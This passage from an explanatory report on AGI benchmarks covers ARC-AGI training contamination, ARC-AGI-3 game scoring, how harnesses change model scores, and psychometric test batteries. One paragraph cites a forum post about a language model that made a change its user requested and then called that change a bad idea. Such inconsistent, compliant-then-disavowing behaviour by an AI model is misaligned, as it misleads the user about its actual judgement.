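Contestants openly train on synthetic puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system whose developers thought the official data too small to train on directly. They generated more than 2.3 million ARC-like puzzles using symmetries and *cellular automata* (grids in which each cell changes according to its neighbours), then trained a model of about 200 million parameters. Commercial developers say much less about their training data. ARC Prize believes these developers' reasoning models were also trained heavily on such puzzles, "either incidentally or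 intentionally".

If this practice had taught models to find rules in general, they should also do well on other kinds of unfamiliar problems. But in March 2026, when leading models had nearly mastered the grids, they scored below 1% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. This is only weak evidence that they hadn't learned the general skill, because the games also require exploration and planning over many moves, and a model could be good at finding rules but bad at those.

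Systems that have had little or no practice offer another comparison. Their developers built them to see how far a machine can get on very little data:

| System | Preparation | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | None: a new network for each puzzle, trained only on that puzzle | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | No pretraining; 7 million parameters | 45% | 8% |
| Vakde's model | None before the test; trained from scratch on the puzzle sets, with test answers hidden | 44% | 7% |
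| AlexNot | No neural network; hand-written pattern detectors guide a search for short programs | Not given | 13.33% |

Chollet and colleagues report the first two results. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* and Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* report the others. Some of these scores are for public puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable with the contest results.

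The scores are low, but they are better evidence of learning from a few examples than a much higher score from a model whose training data is unknown. CompressARC is the clearest case because it trained on no puzzle except the one it was solving. AlexNot is less clear because its developers built in some of the necessary knowledge by hand. Vakde argues that ARC-AGI-1 is still unsaturated as a test of data efficiency if you ignore language models and systems that use "tons of synthetic data". That seems right. The grids can still measure what Chollet wanted to measure when the tester knows what a system trained on, but developers of commercial models rarely disclose this.

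How much Chen's 91.25% tells us about adaptation also depends on how many ARC-like puzzles the system had practised on and how closely they resembled the private ones. The winning code is public, so other researchers can investigate this by retraining the system with less practice.

### Gemini's colour code

ARC Prize's main evidence that a commercial model had trained heavily on ARC data is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize had given the model a puzzle as an array of digits, in a prompt that did not mention ARC or colours. The model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the colours ARC assigns to those digits.

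The digit 6 has no inherent connection to magenta. A model that picked two different colours at random from ARC's ten would match both digits about once in 90 tries, and it would first need the list of ten. So the model had almost certainly learned the colour code in training and recognised the format from the digits alone. Recognising the format could also help it solve the puzzle, because it could start with the kinds of rule ARC designers like.

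However, the line doesn't show that Gemini had seen any private puzzles. The public ones have been online since 2019, along with plenty of code and discussion, and ARC Prize intended developers to train on the training set. A model could pick up the colour code from this material without practising on synthetic puzzles. The line also doesn't show how many points the knowledge was worth, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot quantify the effect or tell whether it was deliberate.

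Testers could learn more by shuffling the digits, or replacing them with unfamiliar symbols, and seeing how far the score falls. This would measure how much a model relies on the familiar code. It would not detect practice on the rules themselves, since "keep the longest bar" is the same rule in any notation. To detect such practice, testers need puzzles from a different source that people find about equally hard. ARC Prize has reached a similar conclusion and now recommends that private puzzles differ in kind from any public examples.

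### Right answers from the wrong rules

A correct grid doesn't reveal which rule produced it. Melanie Mitchell and other researchers examined this with ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles in the ARC format. ConceptARC groups its puzzles by concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", so researchers know which idea each puzzle is supposed to test.

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Beger, Mitchell and colleagues asked models for the rule as well as the output grid. They judged whether each rule was correct and whether it used the intended concept, and compared the results with rules that people had given. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy. But their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did, and more often relied on surface features, as a rule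 such as "keep the bar with the higher digit" would.

When the models received the grids as images, their accuracy fell sharply. The quality of their stated rules fell less, because models often described the right idea and then drew the grid incorrectly. Counting correct grids may therefore have underrated the models' grasp of the concepts when the grids were images, while it overrated their grasp in the other format.

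This method is limited because a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. A person who solves a puzzle at a glance may also explain it badly afterwards. The models date from 2025, so the proportions have probably changed, but the basic problem remains because ARC scores only the grid.

### What the scores measured

ARC Prize argues that its first test detected the arrival of reasoning models. For five years, developers made language models much larger and trained them on much more text. Scores on many other benchmarks rose, but scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely changed until the reasoning model o3 appeared. The "ARC-AGI-3" paper says that no other benchmark at the time pinpointed this change, and that even the newest language models do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they cannot reason before answering.

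Exposure to the public puzzles alone cannot easily explain the jump, because they had been online for years before GPT-4o, which still scored only 5%. However, Chollet said that o3 had trained on the public training set (quoted in Willison, 2024), so some of its advantage may have come from practice. The jump was also less sudden than a comparison with GPT-4o suggests. Two weeks before o3's result, Berman had published a score of 53.6% from a program that used a language model to write and improve many candidate solutions in Python.

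The other reading is that the scores later stopped measuring adaptation to anything new. During 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI began to report ARC-AGI results when they released models, which gave each a commercial reason to raise its scores. Reasoning models had also made dense practice much more useful, because they could generate reasoning to train on. Under these conditions, Goodhart's law predicts that scores will become a less reliable measure of the ability they were meant to test.

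Both readings can be right, since they mostly concern different years. The rise in 2024 is good evidence that AI systems had gained an ability that earlier language models lacked. The rise from 24% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 is much weaker evidence of adaptation, because practice could account for an unknown share of it. It still reflects engineering progress. ARC Prize said in late 2025 that engineering was the main obstacle left to a high score, while improving efficiency would still take new ideas.

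ARC Prize has never treated a high score on either test as proof of AGI. In its review of the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that AGI had "Not yet" arrived. It argued that AI systems reason well only in fields where they already have plenty of knowledge and can check their answers, whereas people can reason about things they know little about. It also wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were still science fiction. That claim looks less secure now, since by December, according to Faisal, ARC Prize was citing AI's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. It is aiming its next test, ARC-AGI-4, at invention.

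Chollet has proposed a different standard, under which AGI has arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This explains why ARC Prize replaces each test as models master it. Replacing the tests leaves the standard unchanged, although critics may see it as moving the goalposts. However, nobody can confirm that the standard has been met, because failing to think of such a task doesn't prove that none exists.

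## ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, leading AI models had nearly mastered ARC Prize's earlier grid puzzles but scored below 1% on the new test. By December, one model had scored 100%. Both the models and the software around them, called the harness, had improved a great deal. The same model can score more than 30 points higher in one harness than in another.

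### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games. The player looks at a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn, such as pressing one of up to five keys or clicking a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win.

ARC Prize's report on the test, *ARC-AGI-3*, names four abilities that the games are meant to require. An invented game illustrates how they fit together. Its screen shows a white square, a wall, two orange blocks in front of the wall and a blue outline behind it.

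- *Exploration* means getting information by acting. The player tries the keys, finds that they move the white square, and bumps into an orange block. A gap opens in the wall.
- *Modelling* means turning observations into rules that predict what will happen next. After a few more tries, the player works out that touching either block opens the gap for five turns.
- *Goal-setting* means deciding what to aim for. The blue outline is exactly the size of the white square, so perhaps the square belongs inside it.
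- *Planning and execution* means finding a sequence of moves and changing it when it fails. The first block is six moves from the gap and the second is four, so the player has to use the second.

The first level of each game is deliberately easy and teaches the basic moves. Later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only the same core knowledge they needed for the grid puzzles.

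ARC Prize also wanted every game to be different from the others, and used program length as a rough check. Suppose a 400-line program solves game A and a 600-line program solves game B. If somebody can write a single program of 500 lines or fewer that solves both, it is at most half their combined length, and the games are probably too alike. This check is related to the shortest-program measures in Chollet's formula, but is more practical. It compares the games only with each other, so it cannot show how much they resemble what a model saw in training.

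To rule out wins by luck, ARC Prize required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, except on some easy opening levels.

Like the grid puzzles, the games are divided into public, semi-private and fully private sets, which contain 25, 55 and 55 games respectively. In April ARC Prize described the public games as much easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes the public set as harder than the semi-private set. Either way, scores on different sets are not directly comparable.

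### A score for economy

In a preview contest in 2025, the two best entries tried as many actions as they could in the hope of stumbling on a winning combination. ARC Prize did not want to reward that, so it designed a score that depends on how many actions a player needs. It calls the score *Relative Human Action Efficiency*, or RHAE. For each completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ actions taken)²

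The baseline is the median number of actions among the people who finished the level. Squaring the ratio increases the penalty for extra actions, so an agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. The test stops an agent that reaches five times the baseline, where the score has fallen to 4%.

An agent that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level. (The printed formula squares this cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the text around it gives 115%.) Later levels count for more, because the first can sometimes be won by chance. Here is an invented game with six levels and a baseline of 20 actions for each:

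| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | 16% | 0.80 |
| 6 | 6 | Did not finish | 0% | 0.00 |

The weights add up to 21 and the last column to 6.72, so the agent scores 32% for the game, although it finished five of the six levels. Another rule stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the others. In this game, an agent that fails the last level can score at most 15/21, or about 71%. The total score is the average over all the games.

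RHAE is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence than the percentage of grid puzzles solved was, because each action gives the agent experience and the score falls as the agent needs more of it. It still doesn't account for what a system learned before the test. It also doesn't measure computation, since only moves in the game count as actions and a model can do any amount of reasoning between them. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, while Astra's best run in the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each.

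### What a human score of 100% means

ARC Prize advertises ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the 100% figure does not mean a typical person would finish every game.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of attempts and solutions for each public game. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did. Across the 25 games, people completed 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

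The baseline has the same bias towards people who succeed. The baseline for level 5, for example, comes only from players who got that far, so it excludes anyone who gave up on level 4. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player for each level, but switched to the median in April because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that nobody else could match. At the same time, it raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% so that one poor level would not spoil an otherwise excellent game. Together, the changes added only about half a point to scores.

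OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public set. OpenAI had a reason to prefer a lower human score, since its model was being compared with it. But 48% is plausible because testers left more than half of their attempts unfinished and got partial credit for the levels they completed.

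The commenter momom2 called the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had chosen its statistics to produce the result. The accusation is partly fair, because the headline compares a model's average score with a standard that the average person does not reach. However, ARC Prize published the counts that reveal this, and the choice of standard hardly mattered in March, when models scoring under 1% were far below both 48% and 100%. The choice matters much more for a model that scores 40% or 60%, which could be close to an average person and still look like a failure.

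### Under 1% to 30%

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. These results and the next few are for the semi-private games in what ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness.

Claude Opus 4.8 later set a new record of 1.5%. ARC Prize's announcement, *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*, linked to a new version of the standard prompt. The original told models that their whole reply would be carried to the next turn. The new one explicitly invited them to add notes for later, so the Standard condition has changed slightly.

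According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month. The GPT-5.6 score puzzled OpenAI, whose model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed, yet could barely play small puzzle games. After looking at the recordings, OpenAI's researchers concluded that the harness was responsible for much of the low score.

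### What the harness threw away

On each turn of a game, the Standard harness worked roughly like this:

1. It sent the model the latest picture of the grid, together with the earlier messages.
2. The model reasoned privately, then wrote a reply that ended with an action.
3. The harness kept the reply but discarded the private reasoning.
4. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages.

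In the game with the orange blocks, Sol might have worked out on its tenth move that the gap stays open for five turns. If it replied with only the key to press, it would have lost that discovery by the eleventh move. Sol could see its past actions and any short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it spent a long time reinterpreting the game before every action.

The fourth step removed the record of the moves themselves. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, 175,000 characters hold only about 42 grids. One late level in a public game takes people about 50 actions, so a model could reach the end of such a level and no longer have the record of how it began.

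OpenAI replaced both steps with settings it uses in its own products. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private thinking from one turn to the next. *Compaction* summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about one-sixth as much text. In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, Sol finished all six.

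OpenAI reported a score only for the two settings combined, so the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also used the public games, and ARC Prize excludes scores on those games from its official leaderboard because developers can prepare for games they have seen. But both of Sol's scores come from the same model on the same games, so familiarity with the games can't easily explain the difference between the scores, unless the new settings helped Sol use that familiarity.

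Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further than changing general settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes their harness, Schema, in which the model writes the rules of each game as a computer program. The harness checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and the model plans its moves inside the program before making them. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

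The Schema scores are self-reported and somewhat inflated. When a model scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran the game with a stronger model or more reasoning and kept the higher score. As with the private versions on Chatbot Arena, keeping the better of two attempts rewards luck as well as skill. They also had access to the public games while building the harness. Even so, luck could not raise a model's score from 13% to 95%. Models released by July could already work out most of these games when software made them write down and test their ideas.

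### Astra's two scores

In September ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness and in the Provider Adapter, which adds retained reasoning and compaction. It ran each at six levels of *reasoning effort*, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it replies. All these scores are for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
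| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

More reasoning helped a lot in the Standard harness, where Astra had to work out the game again from its notes, but made almost no difference in the Provider Adapter. Runs in the adapter also cost less at every level of effort, at $17,000 to $23,500 each compared with $26,000 to $50,000 in the Standard harness. On the games it solved in both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) in the adapter.

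Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning (the bottom row) as with a little. Perhaps a model with no private reasoning does any thinking in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the adapter, the score in the same row rises from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" really means no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to retain, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses must account for the rise.

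TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from a different harness. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, both from the Standard harness. This is still a huge improvement, so TNW's headline overstates the harness's role. The revised prompt can't explain the improvement either, because ARC Prize introduced that prompt before it tested Sol.

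Astra's notes may explain part of the improvement. ARC Prize found them more precise and compact than other models' notes. In one game, Astra invented a shorthand for the lengths and positions of moving parts, and wrote its plans as a list of changes to make in order. A model that writes notes like these loses less information when the harness discards its reasoning.

With its reasoning preserved and effort set to max, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once the leading models understand a game's rules, they generally need about as many actions as people do. It had expected people to keep an advantage, because even an AI that could finish a game might need much more exploration.

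### How the ranking changes

Faisal's report on the December results gives both scores for two newer models, but only the Standard score, 81.2%, for a third, Claude Fable 5.2. ARC Prize's own list gives Fable 97.72%. The list does not name the harness, but the figure must come from the adapter because it differs from the Standard score.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
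| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads with the Standard harness and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but the adapter scores are too close to the ceiling to rank these models. Each of the 55 games is worth about 1.8 points, so first and last place are less than one and a half games apart. ARC Prize also runs each model only once. GPT-6 Astra's adapter scores varied by about three points, and more reasoning did not reliably raise them.

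Gemini matches Fable in the adapter but trails it by 31 points in the Standard harness. It may be just as good as Fable at learning new games but worse at leaving itself notes. Someone who saw only the Standard scores would conclude that it is much worse at learning the games.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private games without OpenAI's settings. In July, The Decoder compared these scores and reported that OpenAI's settings had put Sol ahead, although the two models had also been tested on different sets of games. TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

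### Which harness is fair?

At first, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, reasoning that a future AGI would not need people to build it a special harness for each new task. If every company could use its own harness, a high score might reflect the engineers' intelligence rather than the model's.

Its early tests supplied strong evidence for this. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The 97.1% shows that the model could read the grid and send its moves correctly, so the format had not been holding it back. But the harness helped on some games and not others, as you would expect if people had built part of the solution into it.

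OpenAI objects that discarding a model's reasoning is also a choice. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and retain that reasoning, and they work that way in its products. A score from a harness that deletes the reasoning is weak evidence of how well the model will perform for a customer.

A common harness can also favour some models. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of connection, modelled on OpenAI's, that lacked features already in the connection to Claude. Even if every model gets identical treatment, models that learned in training to think in their visible replies lose less.

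The comparison with people also favours OpenAI's side. ARC Prize's human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly at these games, and nobody would take that as proof that they lacked general intelligence. The adapter scores therefore seem to be better evidence of whether a machine can learn a new game as efficiently as a person. The Standard scores are more useful for comparing models under fixed conditions, though they also measure note-taking.

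ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them. The website Noqta quotes Chollet as ruling out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowing "general-purpose API settings available to all API users". An API is the connection through which outside software uses a model. Developers must also report their settings and costs.

This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction because any customer can turn them on for any task. It excludes Schema and the Duke harness, at least from the main leaderboard. The distinction is sensible, but what the rule allows will change. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to be built into commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. If a company offers every customer a setting that makes a model write and test a program that simulates its surroundings, the rule will allow the main idea behind Schema.

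The rule also doesn't cover training. A developer could generate many similar games and train a model on them, and the model would then need no special harness. ARC Prize believes developers did this with the grid puzzles. It tried to make this harder by giving the private games mechanics that barely appear in the public ones. Its reports don't establish how much practice Astra had with such games.

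ARC Prize's annual contest allows purpose-built systems because it is meant to encourage new ideas that everyone can share. Tufa Labs won the 2025 preview with 12.58% on three hidden games, and won the full contest in 2026 with 72.56%. The $700,000 Grand Prize remains unclaimed.

### The AGI claims of September 2026

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described ARC-AGI-3 as saturated at 99.9%. According to TNW, the draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%. Both numbers match ARC Prize's adapter results, 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort. The gap is less than one game, so switching to the better run made little practical difference, but the announcement used the highest of six scores.

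TNW wrote that OpenAI had declared, based on this score, that the AGI era had begun. Greg Brockman was more guarded that month, saying only that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that it had.

ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize cited the narrowness of its test as a reason for caution. Unlike much of ordinary life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

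Critics could fairly say that ARC Prize had been less cautious about negative results. When it published its human data in April, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later, a model had beaten the human baseline on nearly every level. ARC Prize's April statement is consistent with its caution about the model's high score, because it treats a pass as necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

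No model has quite passed by ARC Prize's own criterion, which applies to scores on the Standard harness. The best score there is still 81.2%. The remaining gap counts against the models only if it is fair to make them lose their reasoning after each move.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the finish line

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first three months of 2027. Faisal reports that it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas as well as known ones. ARC Prize also says it is exploring how to evaluate *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems make better AI systems.

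Invention may be hard to test in this series. ARC Prize kept a game in ARC-AGI-3 only if at least two of about ten ordinary people could finish it, and few ordinary people could produce an important new idea in a 90-minute session. If the new test requires ideas that only exceptional people have, a model could fail it and still match most humans. If it asks for small inventions, such as a new use for a familiar tool, ordinary people can still set the standard, but somebody has to decide which answers are new and good. ARC-AGI-3 avoided that problem because a program could check whether a player had won.

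ARC Prize says that the ARC-AGI series measures the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, and that a new version becomes necessary as the gap changes. But ARC Prize also replaces its tests about once a year in case the questions have leaked, so it would have a reason to publish a new version even if no gap were left. The release of ARC-AGI-4 therefore will not show that a gap remains, though its scores might.

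A series like this can keep producing evidence that a system is not AGI, provided that people accept each test as something an AGI should pass. Because the series has no last test, passing any one test cannot establish that a system is AGI. Chollet's standard is that AGI has been reached when people run out of tasks that are easy for them but hard for AI. To determine when that has happened, ARC Prize would have to say in advance who must try to devise such tasks, for how long, and which harness the models may use. Any such rule would be a convention, and people who wanted a different one could still disagree with the verdict.

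## Test batteries built from theories of intelligence

The ARC-AGI tests focus on one ability, learning to cope with something new. A system could be excellent at that and still forget what it was told a few days earlier. Researchers who want to cover more of intelligence usually list abilities and then look for tests of each one.

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. Critics objected that the test rewards bluffing and reduces many abilities to one verdict. In a 2016 article, Gary Marcus and two other researchers argued for moving beyond Turing's test because intelligence has many dimensions. One suggested replacement was the Winograd schema, a sentence such as "The trophy would not fit in the brown suitcase because it was too large." To say what was too large, a reader has to know something about trophies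 and suitcases. Marcus later co-wrote "A Definition of AGI" with Hendrycks. The paper cites the 2016 article, and its test battery uses Winograd schemas to check whether a system understands single sentences.

### From a theory to a list of tests

A theory of intelligence lists abilities and describes how they are related, so a test designer can use it to find gaps and duplicates in a battery. Suppose a company judges its model by averaging ten popular benchmarks. Six test mathematics, three test programming and one tests reading. The average mostly reflects mathematics, and none of the tests lasts longer than an afternoon, so they don't test long-term memory. If the company's theory treats mathematics and long-term memory as separate abilities, the company should count the six mathematics tests as one and add a test of long-term memory. Extra mathematics tests can still reduce the effect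 of luck and of any one format, but they don't make the battery broader.

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of three psychologists. Raymond Cattell separated the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from the use of acquired knowledge. John Horn added further abilities, and John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of sets of test results to see which scores rose and fell together. The resulting theory has three layers. General intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing come below it, and each broad ability contains narrow ones, such as finding a path through a maze. Since about 2000, publishers have used the theory to revise nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals.

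Psychologists can test people quickly because abilities are correlated. Someone who can define "obdurate" probably knows many other words, and quite a lot of history too, so a test of a few dozen words can estimate how much a person has learned overall.

### A hundred points

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) describes Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal as the first definition of AGI with a basis in psychometrics, the science of mental testing. Each of its ten abilities is worth ten points:

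| Ability | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out how many pens Janet has after buying several bags | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip to three cities with few direct flights | 0 | 7 |
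| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Describe the main conflict in a film you saw last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
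| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as you can in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The ten points for each ability are divided among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, four points are for induction, which means finding the rule behind a pattern, as in puzzles like ARC-AGI's. Two points are for working out what other people believe. In one question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy crisps inside and walks to the till, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould.

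For some abilities, Hendrycks and colleagues set a pass mark on an existing exam. A model gets full marks for science if it earns the top grade in two of the three Advanced Placement subjects of physics, chemistry and biology, whose exams American pupils take for university credit. Testers should also check that the model hasn't memorised the answers, for instance by rewording the questions.

GPT-5's largest gains over GPT-4 were in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It made no progress in retrieving knowledge, partly because both models scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. One question in that part asks for the key strategy that won Napoleon his South African campaign, which never took place. GPT-5 also scored the same as GPT-4 on speed. Both models could read, write and do simple sums quickly enough, but GPT-4 could not handle images or sound, and GPT-5 was slow with them.

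### Memory and its substitutes

Both models scored zero for storing new memories, the ability that lets a new employee learn within a week where the files are and which customer dislikes phone calls. Hendrycks and colleagues say that models without this ability have a kind of amnesia, because users have to explain everything again each time.

Developers can work around this by putting weeks of old messages, or all of a company's code, into the model's *context window*, the text it can take in at once. They can also connect the model to a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of general ability. They argue that long contexts are expensive and stop working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience, and that a search engine can't replace learning from private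 experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's internal values as it learns.

These are good reasons to distrust the workarounds of 2025, but they mostly concern efficiency and capacity, which could improve. Suppose a model kept well-organised notes and used them to recall a conversation a month later as accurately and efficiently as a colleague would. It would pass most of the battery's memory tasks, which require the system to remember things by any method. Someone who still denied that it had a memory would need a separate argument about how memory has to work.

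The battery's rules about tools vary by test. Testers turn search off for common sense questions but leave it on for current affairs questions, such as who the US president is. That seems sensible, since people also check the news, but it means a score depends on many small decisions about which kinds of help count as cheating.

### Is the battery a definition?

"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI in two ways, as matching a well-educated adult and as getting full marks on a list of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their definition "specifies a large collection of well-scoped tasks", so they use the test battery itself as a definition.

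Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the tasks a system can master rather than by the particular datasets it passes. They usually treat a high score on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for mastering a task, and they let testers use the best tests available at the time. If the questions in a reading benchmark leak, testers can replace them without changing what AGI means. This avoids the worst problem of strict operationalism, under which a file of answers could count as AGI. The drawback is that people have to judge whether a system can do each task. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals, and leave readers to decide whose judgement is reasonable.

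The two definitions also disagree about some cases, because a system could match a typical well-educated adult in every respect and still score below 100%. Visual processing includes three points for making pictures and short videos, such as one of somebody typing on a keyboard. Few well-educated adults could make that video without a camera. A full score also requires top exam grades in two sciences, two social sciences and two kinds of history, as well as passing the calculus questions. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not merely someone with a degree.

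The choice of weights matters little for deciding whether a system is AGI, because full marks on every ability add up to 100% under any weighting, but it can change lower scores a lot. If memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the remaining 70% equally, GPT-5 would score about 44% instead of 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues say other weightings could be reasonable and recommend publishing each ability's score alongside the total.

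A list of abilities can also be incomplete. The forum post *a bad definition of agi* describes a language model that made a change its user had asked for and then, when asked whether the change was a good idea, replied that it absolutely was not. The post compares this to a hairdresser who gives you exactly the haircut you requested and then tells you it looks awful. It argues that models lack something most people have, but admits that it is hard to say what. An ability that nobody can describe is difficult to add to a battery, but testers could look for the behaviour in the post's example.

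### Halfway to AGI?

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) took the 57% score as a sign that AI was already halfway to AGI, and argued that ordinary research and engineering would cover most of the remaining distance. Khoja, who co-wrote the battery, estimated a 50% chance that AI would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The blog post *Continual Learning* drew a different conclusion from the same table. It argues that you can extend a trend only if an ability has been improving, and the score for storing memories had stayed at zero. This is a fair objection to treating the total score as a measure of progress towards AGI, since we can infer little from GPT-5's 30-point gain about how hard the last ten points will be. But on a test with pass marks, a model may improve and still score zero if it falls just short of them.

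New scores would help settle this, but in August 2026 the battery's website, maintained by Hendrycks and colleagues, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5, so the published profile no longer describes the best models.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" had left open which tasks a general intelligence should be able to do. In March 2026 a DeepMind group that included three of its authors, Shane Legg, Meredith Ringel Morris and Allan Dafoe, offered a partial answer. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

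- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which includes knowing what you don't know
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting a tempting but wrong response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A nurse who calms a frightened patient, for instance, has to notice his expression, remember what he said earlier and choose her words.

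CHC theory comes mainly from patterns in people's test scores. Burnell and colleagues also drew on laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, and their list of faculties is somewhat different. They count learning as a separate faculty, which includes learning by watching others and learning from rewards. Memory includes remembering to do something later, such as buying milk, and discarding outdated information. They don't list mathematics separately. Speed is worth ten points in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery. Burnell and colleagues don't count it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still want testers to measure it.

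They propose testing in three stages:

1. Give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities and vary in difficulty and format. The questions should be private, and an independent organisation should check both the tasks and the results.
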